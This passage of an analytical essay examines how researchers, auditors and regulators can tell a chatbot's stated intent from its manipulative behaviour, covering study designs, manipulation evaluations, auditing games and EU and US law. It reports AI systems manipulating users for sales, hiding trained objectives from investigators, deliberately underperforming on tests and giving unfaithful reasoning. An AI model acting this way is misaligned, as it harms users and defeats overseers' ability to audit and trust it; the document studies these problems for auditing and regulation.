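The counterfactual test is also easy to misapply here. If an agent becomes friendly when a tester makes the user's messages friendly, this does not show that it was cold in order to achieve something. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may attribute intent to a very broad range of adaptive systems. To find a hostile aim, a tester would have to identify an outcome that the coldness served, such as driving the user away, and show that the coldness stopped once that outcome was certain.

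This case also means that behaviour, framing and expectation are not independent, so their shares of an effect cannot simply be added up. Suppose a warning lowers trust by 0.8 points, and 0.3 of those points arise because the user's suspicion provokes colder replies from the agent. Those 0.3 points are an effect of both expectation and behaviour. A researcher who credited them only to the agent would understate the warning's effect. An auditor who compared the transcripts of warned and unwarned users might wrongly conclude that the operator had given them different agents.

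### If language models have no intentions

Some philosophers would object that a chatbot cannot have a motive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that there is no strong evidence for the intentionality people attribute to these systems. It considers the theory that a model's words are about the world because its internal states map onto the world. Even if that theory is true, it does not show that the model uses the mapping intentionally, so a chatbot's sentence could be about panic attacks without the chatbot meaning anything by it.

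Keshet also replies to Dennett that treating a system as if it had beliefs may help to predict it, but does not make those beliefs meaningful for the system itself. This is a fair objection to the claim that predictability is all there is to having a belief. However, it will not persuade anyone who agrees with Dennett, because it assumes that a belief must be meaningful to the system that holds it, which Dennett denies.

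Keshet's argument from training is less convincing. He describes models as learning statistical patterns in text, but GPT-4, for example, was also trained to follow instructions and to be helpful and harmless. Such training can make a system pursue results reliably, whether or not the results mean anything to it. Keshet could accept this, since his main claim is that a model does not own its actions or stand by them. His example is a model that says people ought to keep promises, later justifies breaking them, and cannot reconcile the two.

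If the sceptics are right, it makes no sense to blame the chatbot, to feel betrayed by it or to ask whether it was sincere when it wrote "I care about you". Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, so one can still ask who set the objective, who knew about its effects and who let it continue.

We can still ask about the chatbot's effects, too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs, and people can presumably gain false beliefs in the same way. Researchers can measure how far an agent shifts users' beliefs, as Smith and colleagues did, without deciding whether the agent itself has beliefs.

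A sceptic can also use the counterfactual test, because it compares outputs under different conditions. Although a sceptic can't call the line "Here to support your wellbeing" a sincere promise or a lie by the chatbot, they can still test it as a prediction of what the chatbot will do. The prediction is wrong if the chatbot keeps selling the paid plan to someone who already has a good therapist for free.

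## How can a study or an audit separate stated intent from behaviour?

Users' opinions are poor evidence of whether a chatbot acts on a stated intent such as "Here to support your wellbeing", because those opinions depend partly on what the chatbot does and partly on what users have heard about it. A study can separate these two influences only by varying both. An audit has to establish, independently of users' beliefs, what the chatbot does and what it would do under a different incentive.

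### A warning combined with real behaviour

A two-by-two design randomly assigns each participant to talk to a neutral or a manipulative agent, with or without reading a warning first. The average trust ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented.

| Agent | No warning | Warning | Cost of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Manipulative | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The warning alone lowers trust in the neutral agent by 0.8 points, since that agent does nothing to deserve distrust. Trust in the manipulative agent falls by 1.6 points. The extra 0.8 reflects the agent's conduct, because it appears only when there is manipulation for a warned user to find. If the warning had lowered trust in both agents by 0.8 points, it would have made people more distrustful without making their distrust more accurate.

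Earlier experiments each covered part of this table. The 2023 priming experiment compared roughly the two cells in the top row, Smith and colleagues compared the two in the bottom row when they tested flags on a manipulative adviser, and Sabour and colleagues compared the two in the "no warning" column. Their results can't be combined to complete the table because the agents, warnings and questions all differed.

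A full version needs a large sample, because the difference between the two losses of trust combines the chance error of four averages. If trust ratings varied as much as they did in the priming experiment, a study would need about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8. Only 160 people talked to the GPT-3 agent in 2023. The agents also have to be good enough that people's trust in them can fall, and ELIZA was not.

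### Discernment or general suspicion?

To find out whether a warning helps people tell the manipulative agent from the neutral one, a researcher can ask everyone after the conversation whether the agent tried to manipulate them. A "yes" is a hit if the agent was manipulative and a false alarm if it was neutral. The figures that follow are also invented.

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 30% | 60% |
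| False alarms | 20% | 48% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The warning does not improve people's ability to tell a manipulative agent from a neutral one. It doubles the detection rate, but people also accuse the neutral agent more than twice as often as before.

Signal detection theory separates this ability from the readiness to say "yes". It assumes that every conversation leaves the user with some impression of how manipulative the agent was, and that the user says "yes" if the impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions vary for both agents and overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of the two agents, measured in standard deviations:

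*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Without the warning, z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84, and their difference, *d′*, is 0.32. With the warning, the values are 0.25 and −0.05, and *d′* is 0.30. The warning lowered the threshold by more than three-quarters of a standard deviation but barely changed *d′*. If hits had risen to 60% while false alarms stayed at 20%, *d′* would have been 1.1.

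The same calculation works for the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, if we count reports of bias about the chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first as false alarms. Sensitivity is then about 0.5 for the chatbot instructed to persuade and 0.2 for the one also instructed to conceal its persuasion. For Sabour and colleagues' two manipulative agents combined, sensitivity is about 1.2, although one more suspicious person in the neutral group would have reduced it to 0.9.

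These values describe groups, because each person judged only one agent. People differ in how readily they suspect manipulation, so pooling their answers makes sensitivity look lower than it is for a typical individual. Having each person judge several agents would avoid this, but participants would soon learn what the study was about.

### Keeping the warning from changing the agent

A warned user may write differently, and a language model responds to what the user writes, so the warning may also change the model's behaviour. The two-by-two design assumes that the warning changes only the user.

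Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed the notices on the survey platform and never sent the server running their campaign chatbot any record of which group a participant was in. They also checked the transcripts to confirm that only the notice had varied. But participants who had read the intent disclosure disagreed more openly in their messages, so the chatbot could have replied to them differently even though it had no information about the disclosure.

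This matters to a researcher who wants to know how much of a disclosure's effect comes from expectation alone, but not to a regulator who wants to know the total effect, since real users would argue back too.

Scripted replies solve this problem by giving everyone the same words, as in the robot experiments that Gurney and colleagues re-analysed. But a script cannot answer an unexpected question. A user who asks about medication and receives a breathing exercise may become suspicious for reasons unrelated to the warning.

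A study can also test the supposed feedback loop directly by showing new readers transcripts of real conversations. Some transcripts would come from users who had read a warning and some from users who had not, and the researcher would also warn half of the new readers. If warned readers rate the same transcript lower than unwarned readers do, the difference comes from expectation. If unwarned readers rate the agent as colder in transcripts from warned users, its replies have probably changed.

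The unwarned readers must not know which group a transcript came from. Hiding the label may not be enough, because a message such as "What are you really after?" reveals that the user was suspicious. The researcher can remove the user's messages, but some replies then make little sense. Replay also turns participants into spectators, who may spot a sales pitch more easily than someone in the middle of a panic attack would.

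### Can readers recognise manipulation in a transcript?

In an experiment, the researcher knows which agent had manipulative instructions, but an auditor may not. Even when the instructions are known, they do not prove what the agent did, so someone has to judge its replies.

Smith and colleagues tried this in a pilot for their flagging interface. Two of them independently labelled 100 of the agent's replies, and a language model acted as a third reader. They measured agreement with kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

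κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two readers each flag 30 replies out of 100. If they flagged at random, we would expect them both to flag 9 replies and both to clear 49, giving 58% agreement. If they actually agree on 76 replies, κ is (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.43. If they agree on 60, κ is only 0.05, though 60% agreement may sound high.

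In the pilot, agreement (κ) was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two human readers, but only between 0.01 and 0.11 when the model was compared with them. An auditor who relied on that model would have learned almost nothing about what these two readers considered manipulative.

People can label other features of a conversation much more consistently. When members of the same team classified how users responded to the agent, they reached 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement. They had first discussed 30 conversations and revised the categories, which must have helped. The task was also easier, because anyone can see whether a user asked for a source.

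Recognising many manipulative tactics requires facts that the transcript does not contain. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines an appeal to fear as exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones. A reader who does not know how many people relapse after stopping treatment cannot tell whether a warning about relapse is fair or exaggerated. Under the paper's definition of a false promise, the speaker has no way to ensure the promised result, which the words also do not reveal. Other tactics show only across several replies, as when a chatbot describes rival products briefly and flatly.

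Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model as a judge of manipulation. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched human readers only 57.3% of the time on a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. For a small number of these hard cases, experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, and their agreement with laypeople was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. But 0.15 is very low, so it may be more accurate to say that experts, laypeople and the judge all disagreed with one another about these cases.

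The flags that Smith and colleagues tested came from the agent's own plan for each reply, which avoided the labelling problem. But a plan is a form of stated intent, and the agent may not carry it out. None of the 12 people who tried the prototype rejected a label outright, and several said the labels matched what they had already sensed. That is mildly reassuring, although the participants had also learned from the labels what to look for.

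### More manipulative tactics, similar effects

Even a perfect count of an agent's tactics would not show how much it influenced people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured tactics and effects separately for the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, with 10,101 participants.

In two conditions, the model had a covert goal, such as winning the participant over to one side of a policy debate. In one, it also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency or pressure to conform. In the other, it had instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group read cards with arguments instead of talking to the model. The table shows the policy results, with percentages of people calculated from the published counts.

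| | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a manipulative cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Already neutral or in favour, and became much more so | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Opposed at first, and changed sides | 31.5% | 45.7% | about 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Gave up part of their bonus for a donation | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |

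The share of replies with a cue more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but none of the four effects on people differed clearly between the two versions of the model. The confidence interval for the difference in the share of people who changed sides is about −2 to +10 percentage points, so the extra cues could still have raised that share moderately.

Users' impressions of the model's motives also hardly differed. Participants rated how far its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average rating was 3.64 out of 5 with the covert goal alone and 3.50 with the extra cues. An operator who relied on this rating would have missed most of the change in behaviour.

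Manipulative instructions can make a difference. In the health studies, 55.1% of participants who initially preferred the other food supplement switched when the model was instructed to use manipulative cues, compared with 40.7% when it had only the covert goal and 46.3% of those who read the cards. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening an existing preference. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy studies, so their frequency in the other conversations is unknown. The version without manipulative instructions was also told not to deceive, which could explain part of the gap.

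In the policy conversations, users moved less towards the model's goal when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on users' sources of information. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model may appeal to guilt because a user has resisted everything else, and then guilt would look ineffective even if it helped a little.

The cards also favoured one side, so the experiment compares a one-sided chatbot with one-sided reading. Like the campaign experiment, it has no balanced conversation as a baseline.

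Auditors often replace human participants with simulated ones, because simulations cost less and harm no one. When another language model played the user in policy conversations, cues appeared in 64.5% of replies with the manipulative instructions and 22.3% with only the covert goal, more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think that simulated users behave differently from real ones, and point out that simulations allow more adversarial instructions than would be acceptable with people. An auditor should therefore not report a rate from simulated conversations as the rate customers face.

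In the simulations' baseline condition, the model was instructed only to help the user reach a decision, and the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies. Without a baseline like this, an auditor who found cues in 3% of a company's transcripts could not tell whether that was a warning sign or the judge's usual error rate.

### Changing the incentive and keeping the request

A chatbot may frighten its users out of habit or because frightening them sells subscriptions. The counterfactual account of intention in the previous section suggests a way to tell which. A tester sends the same requests to the same model under two sets of instructions that differ only in the incentive.

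Suppose, using invented numbers, that the subscription-selling chatbot mentions relapse in 38 of 100 conversations when its instructions reward upgrades, and in 14 of 100 when they reward an improvement in symptoms. This difference alone would not be conclusive, because language models can react to any change in wording. The tester therefore also needs a version that still rewards upgrades but changes an irrelevant detail, such as the company name. If the chatbot mentions relapse in 36 of 100 conversations with that version, the drop to 14 is probably due to the incentive. If it mentions relapse in only 15, the model may just be sensitive to changes in wording.

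Salvi and colleagues used a version of this test by choosing at random which books were sponsored. The same novel was sponsored in some conversations and not in others, so its quality could not explain why the chatbot praised it more when it was sponsored. An auditor examining a real shop would not have this advantage, because companies choose which products to promote and may choose their best.

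The tester also has to compare the questions an agent asks, not just its final recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies a simulated shopping assistant that can favour a product through its questions. If the sponsored laptop has the longest battery life, the assistant asks how much battery life matters. The user answers truthfully but never mentions that they care most about weight. An unbiased second program can then recommend the best laptop for the stated needs and still choose the wrong one for the user.

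That simulation tested a mild commercial instruction and an explicit instruction to steer through questions alone. The mild instruction had no effect, so an operator's commercial aim does not necessarily change what an agent does. The simulation also included cases in which the sponsored product was the best choice. A test without such cases would count every sponsored recommendation as evidence of manipulation.

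Implementation details can easily distort tests like these. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations and found three errors that the original paper's description had not ruled out. None of them caused an obvious failure. Its results include the record of every trial and the judges' labels, so other researchers can check them, which makes it much easier to trust than an audit that publishes only its conclusion.

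Outside auditors can rarely change the operator's instructions, but they can change the user's circumstances, for instance by telling the chatbot that the user already has a good therapist for free. This is a weaker test because it also changes what good advice would be. If the aim comes from training, editing the instructions won't remove it, so the developer would have to train a second model with a different reward and compare the two.

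### What a model says about itself

Asking a model what it is trying to do is much easier than testing how it behaves, but the answer may mislead. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses two terms from economics to explain why. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. For example, a chatbot might state that it would never pressure a vulnerable person, then recommend the paid plan to every user who mentions loneliness.

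*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial difference between the values that language models state and the actions they choose on the basis of values. *AI Revealed Preferences* improves on studies in which models only describe their choices, because its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. All 20 had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. However, a preference for one kind of work over another is very different from an inclination to manipulate users.

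A model whose choices contradict its stated principle is not necessarily lying. It may state the principle because such principles are common in its training data, with no connection to whatever determines its choices. In either case, an auditor can't use the stated principle to predict the model's behaviour.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is another statement by the model rather than a direct view of its motives, and an auditor can test it in the same way. Suppose the chatbot recommends the paid plan only when its instructions reward upgrades, but its written reasoning in those conversations mentions only the user's symptoms. That reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out something that determined the answer. Reasoning that mentions the sales target is more informative, but the auditor should still check that the recommendation disappears when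 the target is removed.

### Looking for an objective that nobody has disclosed

In the tests described so far, the tester knew which incentive to change. In an auditing game, researchers secretly train a model to have some objective or habit, and investigators try to work out what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective.

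Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and used an AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Some of the behaviours resemble the manipulation discussed earlier, including flattering everybody, self-promotion, and steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached to the model. Further training taught the models not to admit their hidden behaviours.

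The investigator chatted with each model 16 times for every set of tools and made ten guesses per attempt. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many document openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text. This could bring out material that the model withheld when answering as an assistant.

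The investigator's success depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the models. It identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts, averaged across tools, in the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. The figure was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, and for these no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Auditors of a commercial product do not know which of these models it resembles, so they can conclude little from a failed search.

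Behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation was the easiest to find. The investigator reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and the pursuit of emotional attachment just by chatting with the models, even though confessions were rare. An auditor may therefore be able to establish that a companion app fosters attachment without a confession or access to the model's internal workings.

Behaviour that depended on who was asking was much harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator seldom discovered this by chatting with the model. For the versions with weaker training against confession, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. These imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic,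 which showed the investigator what to test. A chatbot that sold only to people in distress could likewise pass an audit if all the test users were cheerful.

Confessions were unreliable too. When one tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Neither a denial nor a confession is therefore enough to establish whether a model intended to manipulate without evidence from its behaviour.

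These success rates are all signal-detection hit rates, because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the investigator had instructions to find it. The benchmark does not measure how often the same investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, which could easily happen with ten guesses. Adding such models would provide the false-alarm rate. A more capable investigator might raise the hit rate, but hidden aims that arise by accident during training may also be harder to recognise than ones researchers plant deliberately.

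A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier research on models that recognise tests and on models that deliberately do badly in tests of their abilities. Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that the replies alone were not enough to identify the deliberate underperformers. Test conversations should therefore look like real ones, with spelling mistakes, changes of subject and users who have no obvious connection to an audit. Auditors should also compare their transcripts with a random sample from ordinary use, collected with users' consent. If the chatbot recommends the paid plan twice as often to customers as to matched test users, the test results are not a sound basis for judging how it treats customers.

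## Should the law look at intent, effect or disclosure?

A regulator who finds the subscription-selling chatbot frightening its users still has to say what makes this unlawful. The reason could be that someone meant to manipulate the users, that the chatbot was likely to distort their decisions, or that nobody told them about its sales target. Some versions of the chatbot would be unlawful under one of these tests and lawful under another.

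| Version of the chatbot | Intent test | Effect test | Disclosure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator secretly tells it to frighten users into upgrading, but the pitch is too clumsy to sway anyone | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Training on sales figures teaches it to frighten users, and nobody at the company notices | Lawful | Unlawful | Unclear, because the operator has no aim of its own to disclose |
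| The operator announces the sales target, then has the chatbot frighten users during panic attacks | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |

An intent test fits the idea that punishment requires fault, and it lets a regulator act on a bad instruction before anyone has bought anything. But intent is hard to prove when the chatbot's aim came from training, or when managers asked only for "better retention" and never read the transcripts. A law based only on intent would give companies a reason not to find out what their chatbots do.

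### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans an AI practice when four conditions are all met. First, a company or other body markets the AI system, puts it into service or uses it. Second, the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Third, these techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Fourth, that decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

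Grammatically, "purposefully" describes the technique, while "the objective, or the effect" describes what the technique does to behaviour. On a strict reading, a regulator would therefore have to prove that someone chose a manipulative technique on purpose, but not that they meant to distort anybody's decisions. This would reconcile "purposefully", which suggests that intent must be proved, with "or the effect", which suggests that it need not be.

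The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take a broader view. They count a technique as purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if nobody intends harm. The ban can even cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback without anyone wanting it to, a point for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. Intent to distort behaviour is therefore sufficient for the third condition but not necessary.

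When a regulator does rely on an objective, that objective may belong to the provider that developed the system, the deployer that uses it, or the system itself. The Commission also separates this objective from the provider's official purpose for the system, so the line "Here to support your wellbeing" would not be a defence.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice could give "purposefully" more weight. The Commission itself says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high.

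Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is also exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. The guidelines don't explain how to tell incidental manipulation from manipulation that a system has learned. "Incidental" can't simply mean without an aim, because the guidelines expressly include habits learned from training data. How often the behaviour occurs may be a better guide, since a frightening remark looks incidental if it occurs in one conversation in ten thousand, but not if it occurs in one in three.

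### How much harm is enough?

In a Commission example that closely resembles the pitch after a panic attack, a company secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but Article 5 prohibits manipulation only when significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

Whether harm is significant depends on how severe, lasting and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Suppose the paid plan costs €15 a month and the chatbot frightens 100,000 people into buying it. Together they lose €1.5 million a month, but the ban may not apply, because the Commission says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. The case for applying the ban would be much stronger if users gave up effective treatment, fell into debt or became dependent on the chatbot.

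Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission gives an example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The guidelines define disability as a long-term impairment, so a lasting panic disorder might qualify, but a single panic attack would not. Loneliness does not count as a specific social situation, although exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

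Consumer law is a more promising route against ordinary overselling. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it does not require significant harm. The European Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way.

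### Proving an effect

An effect test protects users from manipulation that nobody planned, but it is hard to show whether the manipulation changed a particular person's decision. In the earlier invented example, a warning about relapse led to 30 upgrades, where a plain description would have led to 10. The warning made the difference for 20 of the 30 buyers, but nobody can tell which ones.

Article 5 largely avoids this problem because the effect need not have happened yet. Authorities ask what the technique is likely to do to an average member of the group the system affects. If the messages are too personalised for an average to be useful, they may consider a particular individual instead. But an effect is hardest to establish in those cases, since nobody else received the same messages.

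The operator often has the best evidence of a pitch's effect. If it tried both pitches on randomly chosen customers before deciding which to keep, its results would show how many extra sales the warning produced. They would not show whether the warning had manipulated those customers or told them something useful, so a regulator would still need to examine the pitch.

### American law on deception and companion chatbots

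The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, also looks at likely effects. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. For example, an app for people with anxiety could not defend a warning about relapse by arguing that a calm reader would dismiss it.

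A false claim that most users relapse without the paid plan would be fairly easy to call misleading. A start screen that reads "Here to support your wellbeing" is a harder case, because people may still expect an app to promote its own subscription. An accurate remark about relapse might not mislead anybody, even if the app makes it just after a user's panic attack.

The FTC's separate unfairness test may fit that last case better. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under the FTC's policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial. The 100,000 subscriptions that might escape Article 5 could therefore meet this test in the United States, if the regulator could show that users could not reasonably avoid the loss.

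State laws on companion chatbots rely more on notices and safety procedures. New York's law, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Both laws require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

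An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to prevent companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep people chatting, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the law. Neither state's law specifically bans the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded companions using when users tried to leave. Washington State's HB 2225 (2026) would ban some of these tactics for minors, such as feigned distress or guilt, but no earlier than 1 January 2027.

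A list of banned tactics lets a regulator look for violations in the transcript without proving a motive or measuring an effect, but companies can switch to tactics not on the list. In the farewell experiment, the line that kept people longest was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which expresses neither distress nor guilt.

### What companies have to disclose

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act (*Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*) has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower fines for small and medium-sized companies. It also describes a grace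 period for older systems, until 2 December 2026, that covers only the technical marking of AI-generated content.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception strictly. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough to make it obvious that a user is interacting with one, and calling the system an "assistant" is too vague to serve as a notice. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks periodic reminders will probably be needed for AI companions, health advice and users in distress.

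Such a notice tells users only what the system is, however often it appears. In the UK policy experiment, this kind of notice had no measurable effect on persuasion, but disclosing the chatbot's aim roughly halved its influence.

The Commission says that AI agents that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts must also disclose who they are acting for. A traveller would then learn that an agent works for a hotel, but not that the hotel wants it to fill the most expensive rooms first. Article 50(1) mentions only that the user is interacting with an AI, so a company might challenge even this addition.

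Political advertisers already have to reveal more. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. The European Partnership for Democracy's *TTPA Cheatsheet* (2026) explains that each advertisement must carry a label and name its sponsor and the election, referendum or legislative process it concerns. *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, adds that a public notice must state the amount paid and any use of targeting techniques. If the advertiser uses personal data for targeting, recipients must be told the main criteria and the logic behind them.

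The regulation covers messages by or for political actors, unless these are purely private or commercial, and any message "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law. For the second group, it requires both a likely effect and an intention, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act requires only one of them. The regulation doesn't cover a chatbot that sells wellness subscriptions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but they suggest it as a model for rules that would.

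Naming the sponsor would not be enough for the subscription-selling chatbot. Users who see the company's name on its own app still can't tell whether it judges the chatbot by how much their symptoms improve or by how many subscriptions it sells. Naming the sponsor is more useful for a political advertisement, because voters can guess what the party that paid for it wants.

### An intent notice that someone can check

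An intent disclosure would fill this gap by stating the goal the operator has given the chatbot. For example, the operator could write, "We have instructed this chatbot to encourage free users to buy our paid plan, and it may recommend the plan when you describe a problem." If the operator has also told the chatbot to hide this goal, the notice should say so.

Disclosure lets people decide for themselves and does not require a regulator to judge every sales pitch. But it relies on the honesty of the companies with the most to hide, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosure to be binding and auditable.

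An audit could begin with the operator filing each version of the notice, along with a dated copy of the chatbot's instructions, a description of what its training rewarded, and the targets managers use to judge the chatbot. A notice that mentions only wellbeing would conflict with a target for selling upgrades. The auditor would then test whether the chatbot's behaviour changes with the sales incentive, as described in the previous section, and compare the results with a sample of real conversations.

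An aim that emerged by accident in training might not appear in any of the documents. The duty to disclose should therefore extend to aims the operator has discovered or that reasonable testing would have revealed. Otherwise, a company could avoid disclosing an aim by not testing for it.

A binding notice would also make false claims easier to punish. If the operator declares that the chatbot has no sales target and the audit finds one, the regulator can show that the declaration was false and no longer has to work out what managers privately wanted. In the United States, the FTC would have to show only that the false declaration was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices.

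An honest notice should count in the operator's favour, and the European Commission treats explaining a system's objectives as a feature of lawful persuasion. But it should not be a complete defence. Someone having a panic attack, for example, may have clicked past the notice weeks earlier. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 state that meeting the transparency rules does not make a system lawful, and its guidelines on Article 5 say the ban can protect people who know about an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it.

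I think liability should depend mainly on the likely effect, with a separate duty to disclose the aim. Intent could affect the size of the penalty, and Article 99(7) of the AI Act already lists whether an infringement was intentional or negligent among the factors in setting a fine. A company that told its chatbot to frighten people would be fined more than one whose chatbot learned to do so in training, but both would have to stop their chatbots from doing it.
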